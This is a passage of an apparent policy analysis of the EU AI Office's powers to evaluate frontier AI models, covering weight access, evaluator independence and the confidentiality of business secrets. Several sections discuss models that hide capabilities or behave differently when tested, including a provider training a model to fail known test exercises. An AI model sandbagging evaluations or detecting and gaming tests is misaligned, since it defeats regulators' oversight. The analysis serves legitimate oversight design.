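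BSA has a point in this case, because a model's hacking ability is in its weights and source code does not show it. But the code can explain a misleading test result. The program that ran the developer's own tests might have stopped the model after two minutes, or not given it tools that a real attacker would have. The code that handles customers' requests might send suspicious ones to a weaker model, so an evaluator using the API would have tested the wrong model. An evaluator who finds such a problem knows which test to run again.

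An evaluator with the weights can run the model without the provider's filters. The evaluator can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer, and compare those from an obvious test with those from what looks like real work. A consistent difference might show that the model distinguishes between the two. Researchers are still learning to interpret such patterns, so a difference alone would not prove that the model is hiding anything.

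Further training, or fine-tuning, gives a more direct test. Suppose the model solves 2 out of 100 hacking exercises. The evaluator trains it briefly on 50 worked solutions and then gives it 100 new exercises, of which it solves 60. Fifty examples are unlikely to have taught it that much, so it probably had most of the ability already. To check, the evaluator can give the same training to a model known to be weak at hacking. If that model also solves 60, the training taught more than expected, and the result is weak evidence that the first model already had the ability. If the first model instead still solves only about 2 after several attempts at fine-tuning, the developer's report looks much more credible, although the evaluator still hasn't proved that the model lacks the ability.

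BSA objected most strongly to giving the AI Office access to model weights. It argued that regulators expect developers to guard weights closely, so demanding access would be contradictory, and that other governments with weaker security or hostile aims might then make the same demand. It also argued that access through an API, joint testing or a secure computing environment would meet all of the AI Office's needs. As BSA pointed out, the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give evaluators the weights. Under the Code, they can instead allow testing through an API, on the provider's premises or on secure hardware.

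The concern about theft is serious, but the Code's standard is not a good guide to what an investigator needs. It covers evaluations that a company arranges for itself, and the Commission may be investigating because it doubts those evaluations. BSA's suggestion of a secure environment is more useful. An evaluator could fine-tune the model and record its activations on the provider's computers without taking a copy away. This would still count as access to the weights, so the suggestion does more to address the concern about theft than to justify deleting weights from the list.

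The Implementing Regulation does not define the **system state** either. The term presumably covers what the system holds while working on a task, such as its standing instructions, its memory of earlier steps, the tools it can use and perhaps its activations. An evaluator who inspects these might find an instruction, invisible to customers, for the model to avoid security work.

BSA wanted to limit this power to inspection, because modifying the state could change a live model's behaviour. But an evaluator often has to change something to find out what causes a result. To check whether a model does badly only when its instructions mention a test, for example, the evaluator can remove the mention and see whether the score rises. To protect customers, an access decision could require that such changes be made on a separate running copy of the model.

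**Hosting infrastructure.** An evaluator could examine the provider's servers to check whether the model it tested is the one customers use, by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each set of weights and comparing the two. This would not show directly whether the model can hack, but the servers may also hold records of how people have used the model, which could reveal real hacking attempts that succeeded.

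BSA pointed out that many providers do not own the machines that run their models. They rent machines from cloud companies or distribute their models through other firms' platforms, and may have no right to give an inspector access. An open model may be running in thousands of places unknown to its developer. BSA asked the Commission to limit this power to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and otherwise to deal directly with the hosting company. The final text contains neither change. In practice, a provider cannot grant access that it has no right to give, and for an open model the AI Office can download the weights and run them itself.

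**Employees' access.** A standard based on employees' access is useful because it lets the Commission require a provider to make available tools that outsiders don't know exist and so can't request by name. One example would be a special program that the company's own security team uses to draw out the model's hacking skills. AI & Partners objected that the standard would differ from one provider to another, PPC Land reports, and it would. BSA added that the wording could cover almost any kind of internal access. To keep a demand within the purpose of the evaluation, the decision could limit it to the access of the teams that work on cyber tests.

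Even an evaluator with all of this might not be able to tell whether the developer acted responsibly. Suppose the model solves 30 of the 100 exercises. The developer may have decided that anything below 50 was safe, and the weights would not show why. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access is necessary but does not let the AI Office see decisions of this kind, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The paper notes that providers do not have to disclose them as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. The Commission could learn about some of them sooner by asking the provider in writing how it chose its limit.

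### Speed, restrictions and logging

An evaluation can fail for technical reasons, so the access decision may set minimum technical requirements, including for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time).

Evaluators need enough throughput to run many attempts, because a dangerous capability may show up only rarely. If a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator who tries *n* times has a probability of 1 − 0.99^*n* of seeing at least one success. With 100 attempts this is about 63%, and with 300 it is about 95%. A 1% success rate is enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times, so the evaluator has to look for successes this rare.

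Suppose each attempt takes 500 requests because the model has to explore a network step by step. The 300 attempts then need 150,000 requests. If the provider allows only ten requests a minute, one exercise will take more than ten days, and a set of 100 will take almost three years. Unless the decision ordering API access sets a minimum speed, a provider could comply with it and still make the evaluation useless by limiting the rate of requests.

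Providers must also ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This should rule out a strict limit on requests, even if the decision does not mention one. It should also rule out an automatic system that suspends the evaluator's account for asking about hacking, and perhaps contract terms that forbid certain tests. The word "materially" leaves room for ordinary precautions, such as requiring evaluators to log in with a security key.

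The most disputed condition concerns logging. Providers normally record who uses a model and what they ask it. The Commission may order a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the "integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. In the hacking case, the provider could train the model to fail the exact exercises it had seen in the logs, and it would also learn what the AI Office suspects.

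CCIA Europe and BSA both wanted the Commission to drop this power. Logs help a company notice intruders, and CCIA Europe argued that switching them off could conflict with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 and with rules that other regulators enforce, such as those on data protection. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot check that evaluators used its code and weights only for the stated purpose. They suggested alternatives such as a controlled testing environment or a logging procedure that both sides agree on.

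Both sides have a good case, and the final wording leaves room for a compromise. The provider should not see the evaluator's questions, but its security staff most need to know when each connection took place and how much data left its systems, which reveals little about the tests. The Commission could order the provider to stop recording the questions and let it keep the rest. The Commission could also keep a full record itself, which would help if the provider later complained of misuse. Deleting the words "and remove" from the draft may also help a little, since the provider can easily switch a disabled system back on afterwards.

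### Where evaluators work and whether they may copy the weights

Each access decision has to set out in its "conditions" where evaluators should examine a model's weights and whether they may copy them, because the Implementing Regulation does not. The Regulation is more precise about documents. For example, the Commission may require a company's outside lawyers to read its case file at the Commission's premises.

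Evaluators could work at the provider's offices or connect to its computers remotely. The weights would then stay where they are, but the provider would control the machines, and the evaluators would have to trust that they were running the right model and that nobody was watching. A copy on the Commission's own computers would avoid this problem, but the Commission would have to buy or rent suitable hardware and protect the copy from theft. File size is not a major obstacle, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

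The provider's best argument against handing over a copy of the model is probably that Article 78 limits the Commission to data that is strictly necessary. If the evaluators can fine-tune the model and record its activations in a secure environment at the provider's site, the Commission will find it hard to explain why it needs a copy of the weights. It would have a better case if the provider had already interfered with a test. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would also keep the weights where they are.

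Evaluators may also need a continuous flow of information from the provider, for example on how the model behaves in use. The Commission decides how, and for how long, providers share information in real time or close to it. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave providers no chance to suggest secure methods. Under the final text, the Commission may invite a provider to suggest some but does not have to.

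Evaluations have no minimum or maximum length. Uuk wanted the length to reflect the model's complexity and risk, with extra time for models with systemic risk, because evaluation organisations broadly agree that longer access allows more thorough testing. The Commission kept its freedom to decide case by case. This may help evaluators, since a fixed period could easily be too short for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

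### Use of the power so far

The Commission does not appear to have published any access decision. In mid-October 2026, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, noted that the Commission had so far only asked for information. The Commission's account of 25 November describes further requests for information and does not mention an evaluation.

The Commission may also have adopted a decision without announcing it. Uuk had recommended that the Commission publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, so that the public could learn whether anyone had tested the most capable models and with what results. The final text does not require such summaries.

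## Who carries out the evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff. Under Article 92(2) of the AI Act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The Office will probably need both. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires virologists as well as engineers, and few public bodies employ people who have worked on the most advanced models.

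### The AI Office's own staff

When the Commission announced the AI Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for 140 employees and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews (2024). The total included lawyers and policy specialists as well as technical experts. On 30 July 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official. The AI safety team had 38 staff, and the regulation and compliance team had 34.

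Other reports from around that time differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which is almost certainly the AI safety team. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two teams together, one fewer than the total of the official's figures. All of these numbers include everyone in a team, so probably fewer people can run a technical test.

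About ten companies received the Commission's safety questions in August 2026, so the AI safety team has fewer than four members per company. The team also had no head from the office's creation until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Next Web reports that five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

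The Commission wants to expand the office, but the new staff may not arrive until 2027. McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the EU was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, however, the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two teams during 2027.

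### Contractors

The AI Office pays outside organisations to develop tests and, on request, to carry out evaluations. It sought these organisations through a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents.

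In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for "on demand services for complex evaluations". These include uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. It also asks for new testing tools that are private to the Commission, which should stop developers from preparing their models for the tests.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot (FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The work will take three years. FAR.AI's partners are SaferAI, which works on AI governance, and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. SecureBio will adapt existing tests, write new ones and measure how human experts score on them, so that the AI Office can compare a model's score with theirs (SecureBio, 2026). The consortium led by Capgemini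 has a similar job for cyber risks.

The tender offers modest funding for this kind of work. Its value averages about €1.5 million per lot, or roughly €500,000 a year if every lot lasts three years, and the members of each consortium must share that money. The lots may differ in size, and the Commission may have agreed to pay less than the tender's value, but leading AI developers can almost certainly offer more for the same skills.

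### Three ways to appoint an expert

In Article 4 of the 2026 Implementing Regulation, the European Commission gave itself three ways to appoint independent experts. These include inviting applications through an open call that sets out the selection criteria, and using such a call to create a standing list from which it can later choose experts without another selection procedure.

A standing list would save time only if the Commission created it before it needed anyone on it. The open call for the scientific panel closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An evaluation of a model that might already be dangerous could not wait more than eight months for the Commission to select experts.

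The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should be faster. It must first assess whether the evaluation would affect a member's ability to carry out a current panel task impartially. If it would, the Commission gives that task to another member.

The remaining option is public procurement, which suits work that needs a whole team or a laboratory. The AI Office's existing contracts came from a tender that began before the Implementing Regulation existed, and it is unclear whether the contractors would need a separate appointment for each evaluation. If a contractor only writes the tests and officials run them, nobody outside the Commission is evaluating the model. But if the contractor runs the tests, using access the provider was required to give, it is acting on the Commission's behalf and the rules on independent experts should apply.

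### The scientific panel and the lead scientific adviser

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel at most 60 members, and the Commission has filled every place. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission's website lists 11 members from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Two are American and one is Chinese.

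This quota may keep out some people with relevant experience, since many leading developers are American or Chinese. However, Article 4 of the 2026 Implementing Regulation sets no such quota for experts appointed through an open call or procurement.

Most panel members work in academia. Others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair. According to the University of Cambridge, he and four other members belong or used to belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Commission pays members only for specific tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member would have to fit a long evaluation around another job.

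The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The office's 2024 plan included the post, but it was still vacant in December 2025. The European Commission announced Abate's appointment in August 2026, as enforcement began. His work includes model testing and evaluation. The job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), described the adviser as leading the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI.

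Abate is also on the scientific panel, and the Commission still listed him as a member in November 2026. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work, but as adviser he works for the AI Office, which the panel advises. The panel's rules require independence from AI providers, so they do not clearly forbid holding both roles. He would still be wise to abstain if the panel assessed one of the AI Office's own evaluations.

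### The independence test

Article 3 of the 2026 Implementing Regulation applies to every expert the Commission appoints to evaluate a model, however it finds them. In judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- any contracts the expert has had with the model's developer or another AI provider, going back at least 12 months from the evaluation.

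Experts must stay independent throughout their appointment and protect the business secrets they see. They must also declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or could reasonably be seen to compromise it, including interests arising from the circumstances of close family members.

The Commission must consider these ties, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. A complete ban on contracts would be unworkable, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The reason for considering earlier appointments is less clear. An expert who has examined the same company several times might be too friendly with its staff, but would also know where to look for problems.

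The Commission must publish panel members' declarations of interests, so a journalist or a rival company can check them. Article 3 does not require it to publish other experts' declarations. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) considered the independence criteria relevant but comparatively narrow and weak.

### Objections and dismissal

A provider can object to an expert by sending the Commission "reasoned observations" that the expert does not meet the criteria in Article 92(2). Those criteria, which also apply to panel members, are expertise, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 3 does not require the Commission to tell the provider an expert's name before the appointment, or to pause the evaluation while it considers an objection.

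The Commission may end an appointment if:

- a material change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence;
- the expert fails to protect confidential information adequately;
- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

That standard of proof is very high. If a provider showed that an expert had recently advised a competitor, it would have good grounds for concern, but the Commission could reply that one contract does not prove a lack of independence. Even if the provider does prove its case, the Regulation states only that the Commission "may" end the appointment. But the Act requires experts to meet the criteria, so keeping an expert who plainly failed them would give the provider a good argument for challenging the results. (The rule on dismissal also refers to the wrong paragraph for providers'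 observations, which is almost certainly a drafting mistake.)

This procedure gives providers some protection against hostile experts. It gives the public much less protection against experts who are too sympathetic to the provider, because the provider has no reason to complain about them. If an expert had hidden an old consulting contract with the provider, the first ground for dismissal would not clearly apply, because the expert's circumstances would not have changed. The Commission would have to argue that discovering the contract was itself a material change.

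### Experts who have worked for developers

People learn to examine frontier models mainly by working at the companies that build them, or at outside organisations those companies allow to test them. The Code of Practice adds to these ties because its signatories commit to using outside evaluators, and any evaluator they hire then has a recent contract that the Commission must take into account under Article 3.

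The field is also small. In July 2026 the AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of the evaluators that providers use. It selected 20 organisations with relevant experience, and 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If the Commission rejected every organisation with a recent developer contract, it might have few good candidates left.

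The 12-month rule deals only with when an expert left the developer. If an evaluation begins on 1 March 2027, the Commission must take into account that one engineer left the developer in June 2026, but it may still appoint her. Another engineer left in January 2026, outside the minimum period. The words "at least" allow the Commission to consider his employment too, but it does not have to. Yet he may have designed the safety tests that the evaluation is supposed to check, which would matter more than when he left.

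At least two panel members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Both left well over a year before the Commission appointed the panel, so those jobs would fall outside the minimum period. If the Commission excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, it would lose people who know how a developer makes decisions and what its documents might leave out.

A former employee may also still own shares in the developer, and a reassuring evaluation could raise their value. The 12-month rule concerns contracts, so it does not cover shares. The expert should have to disclose the shares in the declaration of interests, but the Regulation does not specify whether they must then sell them or withdraw.

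There is another gap when the Commission appoints a company as its expert. Article 3 covers contracts between that company and AI providers, but it does not clearly cover the previous job of an engineer whom the company hired last month. "Shared personnel" most naturally means people who work for the company and a provider at the same time. The Commission could largely solve this by asking everyone on the evaluation team for a declaration.

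Article 3 also sets no limit on the work experts take after an evaluation. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer later has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The Commission is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts who read a company's case file. They must report such jobs for three years after an investigation ends.

Some outside evaluators may face the opposite complaint, that they are biased against providers. Soares reports that SaferAI, one of the Commission's contractors, helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers. The independence test does not cover such campaigning, because it is not a tie to a provider. A provider could still argue that SaferAI cannot work objectively, but general support for enforcing the law is weak evidence of bias about a particular model.

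The AI Office is considering stronger safeguards for some of the evaluators that providers use. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited proposals for a January workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company over an extended period. Possible topics include cooling-off periods, which usually bar people from moving directly between a company and the body that checks it, and the rotation of individual evaluators. The Commission could apply both ideas to its own experts through the selection criteria for an open call, without amending the Implementing Regulation.

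## The duty to protect business secrets

The AI Act does not let a provider withhold information from the Commission on the grounds that it is secret. A provider must answer a request under Article 91 even if the answer contains trade secrets, and the Commission must keep the answer confidential. The main rules on confidentiality are in Article 78. The July 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, did not change them. It amends Article 77 and Article 95 but no article in between.

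Articles 53(7) and 55(3) place providers' own documentation under Article 78. Article 53(7) covers more than what officials receive. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, take it to include the information that providers give to companies building on their models.

The Commission obtains source code, weights and answers to its questions under Articles 91 and 92, so those two paragraphs do not cover them. Article 78 covers them directly, because it applies to all information and data that anyone obtains while carrying out tasks under the Act.

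### What Article 78 protects

Article 78(1), whose current wording Osborne Clarke reproduces, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. That last group should include a consultancy that writes tests for the AI Office, and probably a company that stores the Office's files.

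They must protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code";
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security interests;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 78 mentions source code but not weights. The omission should make no difference to a provider that keeps its weights secret, because secret weights are a trade secret, and the words "in particular" show that the article's list is not complete. The security interest could matter more for test results. If criminals could use a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, officials would have to protect it even if it were not a trade secret.

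Trade secrets are protected except in "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the EU's trade secrets directive. Those cases are the exercise of freedom of expression, including by the press; revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest; workers informing their representatives; and protecting another legitimate interest that the law recognises. Margoni and King conclude from this that neither secrecy nor transparency automatically takes priority under the Act.

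The exception probably means that a company cannot use Article 78 to stop the Commission from revealing that the company broke the law. It does not permit officials to leak. It applies only to the first item on the list, so an official who gave a newspaper the details of an open investigation could still breach the second.

The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies confidentiality as a means to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. Although the companies that supply the secrets have the most to lose, the recital does not mention their trust.

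### How much the Commission may collect and how long it may keep it

A provider can use the "strictly necessary" limit in Article 78(2) to argue for less intrusive access. The limit also protects secrets more directly, because the less information the Commission collects, the less can be stolen from it.

Article 78(2) refers to the risk posed by AI systems and does not mention models. However, in Article 3(4) of the 2026 Implementing Regulation, the European Commission applied it to the outside experts who evaluate models. It would be strange if the experts had to follow it but the officials who appointed them did not.

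Authorities must also have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Article 78 does not specify what the cybersecurity measures must include, set a maximum period for keeping data, or require the Commission to confirm to the provider that it has deleted anything.

The purpose of keeping documents may last a long time. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine and may then have to defend it in court, so it could reasonably keep a provider's test reports throughout. Its case for keeping a copy of the model's weights after the tests would be weaker. If it expects the provider to dispute the results, it could delete the weights and keep only their digital fingerprint, which officials could use to check that a file the provider supplied later was the same one.

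The Act also does not clearly limit how the Commission itself may use the information it obtains about models. The July 2026 amendments state that what the AI Office collects in investigations of AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", but Articles 91 and 92, on models, contain no such sentence. This matters because some of the AI Office's units promote European industry. If a developer described its training methods in reply to a safety question, an official who used the description to advise a European competitor would plainly breach Article 78. It is less clear whether the official could use it inside the Commission to decide which research to fund. A provider could argue that because the Commission must state the purpose of each request, it may use the answer only for that purpose, but it would be better if the Act said so explicitly.

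### Sharing secrets with other authorities

A provider's secrets may pass from the Commission to the national market surveillance authorities that investigate products built on its model. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can in turn request documents from the market surveillance authority. Article 78 binds each recipient, but every transfer creates another copy, and some of these bodies will have much less experience with computer security than the Commission.

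Article 78(3) has special rules for AI used by the police and by border, immigration and asylum authorities. If disclosing confidential information about certain high-risk systems would endanger security, the authority that received it must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the body using the system. When the police or immigration authorities developed the system themselves, the technical documentation must stay on their premises. Only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or obtain a copy.

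There is no equivalent rule on where the weights of a commercial model must stay or who may see them. An official needs a security clearance to read the manual for a police force's own face-recognition software, but Article 78 does not require one for handling a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The legislators were evidently able to write such a rule, but they may not have expected the Commission to hold weights, which Article 92 does not mention.

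Under Article 78(4), the duty of confidentiality does not affect the exchange of information between authorities or the "dissemination of warnings". If an evaluation showed that a model could find weaknesses in hospital software, the Commission could warn hospitals without revealing how it got the model to do this.

Article 78(5) deals with countries outside the EU. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if:

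- the exchange is necessary;
- it follows the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements;
- they have a confidentiality arrangement with that regulator which guarantees an adequate level of protection.

The provider's consent is not needed, and Article 78 does not require anyone to notify the provider. A provider might well object if it competes with companies from the other country. But the third condition is a real obstacle, because the EU would have to accept that the other authority can keep the information confidential.

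The paragraph also covers only "regulatory authorities". The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and would be an obvious partner for the AI Office, but it has no power to regulate developers. The two could freely discuss testing methods, but it is doubtful that the AI Office could send the Institute a developer's confidential test results without the developer's consent.

### Officials, security rules and outside experts

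EU officials had a duty of secrecy long before the AI Act. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after they leave, so an engineer who moves from the AI Office to a model developer may not tell the new employer the internal details of a rival's model.

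The duty to protect business secrets is hard to enforce against an engineer who changes jobs and uses only what he remembers. If he learned that a certain training method failed at one company, he can steer his new colleagues away from it without handing over a document or explaining why, and nobody may ever notice.

The EU courts apply a general test for what professional secrecy covers. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the General Court required that only a limited number of people know the information, that its disclosure could cause serious harm, and that the interests that disclosure could harm objectively deserve protection. This test is somewhat broader than the definition of a trade secret, because the information need not have commercial value. For example, it could cover a report of an embarrassing security failure.

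The Commission's internal security rules implement this duty. A 2015 Commission decision treats information under professional secrecy as "sensitive non-classified", and staff may see it only if they need it for their work. That should keep a developer's documents away from the AI Office's industry units in most cases. A second 2015 decision sets stricter storage rules for classified information and requires staff to have a security clearance for the higher levels. Business secrets are not normally classified, because classification is for information whose disclosure could harm the EU or its member states. The weights of a very dangerous model could arguably qualify, and the Commission would be wise to treat them as classified if it ever held a copy.

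Outside experts are not officials, so Article 339 would not clearly bind them by itself. The Implementing Regulation therefore says that experts appointed to evaluate a model must comply with that article. They must also commit to protecting the "confidentiality, integrity and availability to the Commission" of the sensitive information they receive. Integrity means nobody alters the information without permission, and availability means the Commission can get it when needed.

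Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, suitable information security protocols, so a professor without a secure laboratory can work in someone else's. The Regulation does not specify what the protocols must contain. It also requires experts to maintain them only for "the duration of their appointment", so protection afterwards depends on whether the expert deleted everything.

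### Requests from journalists and rivals

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right to see documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others. Article 78 does not remove that right, so someone will probably request the AI Office's file on a well-known model eventually.

Suppose the AI Office has evaluated a model and written a report, and a journalist and the Irish subsidiary of a rival developer both ask for it. Neither has to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer after registering a request, with a possible extension of another 15. If it is not clear whether a document that came from the provider should be released, the Commission must consult the provider before deciding, but is not bound by the provider's opinion.

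The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, and in that case it does not weigh the public interest on the other side. If only part of a document falls under an exception, it has to release the rest. For the evaluation report, the likely results are:

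| Part of the report | Likely answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and the dates of the tests | Release once the investigation is over | Little harm to anyone |
| The finding that the model can or cannot carry out serious cyberattacks | Uncertain | A bad result harms the provider, but the public interest is strong |
| Prompts that got past the safeguards | Refuse | Public security |
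| The model's architecture and training methods | Refuse | Commercial interests |

A journalist and a rival company that request the same document would get the same answer, because once the Commission releases a document to one applicant, it has to assume that everyone can see it. Either could argue that the public has an interest in knowing about a dangerous product, but the rival's own wish to catch up does not count.

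The Commission may be able to refuse access to the whole report without reviewing it line by line. For competition, merger and state-aid files, the Court of Justice allows it to presume that disclosure would do harm and to refuse the whole file unless the applicant shows otherwise. The Court allows this partly because those procedures have their own rules about who may see the file. The Implementing Regulation now contains such rules for providers facing a fine, so the Commission has a good argument for a similar presumption, at least while an investigation is open.

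The case law on medicines, by contrast, favours disclosure. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report over the manufacturer's objections, because the company had not shown specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. An evaluation of a model's safety resembles a clinical study more than a cartel file, because its main purpose is to find out whether a product is dangerous. If the Commission chose to publish most of an evaluation report, a developer could not expect to stop it by claiming generally that the whole document was secret.

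An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and can then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, though the model may be obsolete by the time a court decides.

### Remedies after a leak

A provider has its best chance of protecting a secret before the Commission discloses it. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Commission had given a chemical company's confidential documents to a smaller competitor that had complained about the company. The Court of Justice ruled that a complainant may never receive business secrets, and that the Commission should have given the company a chance to go to court before handing over the documents. The same principle should apply when a company that builds products on a model complains to the AI Office about the model's provider. It might also help a provider facing a planned transfer to a foreign regulator,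 if the provider learns of the transfer in time.

If the secret has already been disclosed, the provider can claim damages. Under Article 340 TFEU, the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. The provider must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to give it rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. It has five years to bring the claim.

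Two cases show that such claims can succeed, though awards on this scale would not help an AI developer much. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to protect the identity of a man who had reported his former employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, but awarded him only half of his losses because he had also been careless. In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), the General Court awarded an Italian manufacturer €20,000 because the Commission had breached professional secrecy by publishing a damaging claim about the quality of the company's products.

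Suppose a developer spent €500 million training a model, and hackers copy its weights from a Commission server. To win damages from the Commission, the developer must first show a serious breach. There may have been none if the Commission's security was reasonable and the hackers were very good, because Article 78 requires "adequate and effective" measures and cannot guarantee that they will work. The developer must then prove that the hackers took the Commission's copy and not one held by the developer or its cloud company. Finally, it must quantify its loss, which depends on how many customers it would otherwise have kept.

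A victim of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model would probably find it even harder to get compensation from the EU. The attack is one step further removed from the Commission's mistake, and it is doubtful whether Article 78 gives rights to anyone other than the owner of the information.

The Commission can also discipline staff who leak secrets. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, penalties range from a written warning to dismissal, and the Commission can reduce a retired official's pension. The threat should deter most people from selling a secret, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as opening an infected attachment.

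A developer may have a more direct claim against an outside expert. The trade secrets directive makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality, so the developer could sue the expert in a national court. However, an expert who is an individual or a small nonprofit would be unable to pay €500 million in damages.

### Weights in official hands

All of these remedies depend on money being able to repair the damage, and it cannot when the weights of a highly capable model are stolen. The rules on official secrecy therefore need to prevent theft, but they are too general on this point.

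The Code of Practice is much more specific about what developers should do. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models, and to encrypt those weights in storage and transit. Neither Article 78 nor the Implementing Regulation sets comparable requirements for the Commission or its experts. The Regulation does require a qualified electronic signature on documents sent digitally, but a signature only proves who sent a document and doesn't prevent others from reading it.

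Its transmission rules are also poorly suited to model weights. Information must normally be sent to the Commission digitally. If this is impossible or exceedingly difficult, documents may go by registered mail, and hand delivery is allowed only if that fails too. For a frontier model's weights, an encrypted drive carried by two trusted people might well be safer than digital transmission or registered mail.

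The Commission can use the conditions of each access decision to fill these gaps, but a provider cannot be sure of this until it sees the decision.

The industry could make a stronger argument than BSA's objection to handing over weights by pointing out that the AI Office now holds about ten leading developers' answers on how they protect their models against theft. A hacker who broke into the AI Office could therefore learn about more companies than one who broke into a single developer. Even without any weights, a hostile state could use those answers to work out which company is easiest to steal from and where to start, and no promise of confidentiality makes them less attractive to steal.

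Hackers have recently stolen data from the Commission. On 24 March 2026, the Commission's cybersecurity centre received alerts about unusual activity in a rented Amazon Web Services account. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the attackers got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. The Commission received this version through normal software updates, according to Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*. The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the content of emails. On 28 March, a criminal group called ShinyHunters published the data.

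The breach affected up to 71 clients of the service that hosts EU websites. Of these, 42 belonged to the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies. The group claimed to have more than 350 gigabytes of data, including confidential documents and contracts. Compression may explain the difference from CERT-EU's figure. SecurityWeek reports that this was the second breach the Commission had confirmed that year, after an intrusion disclosed in February.

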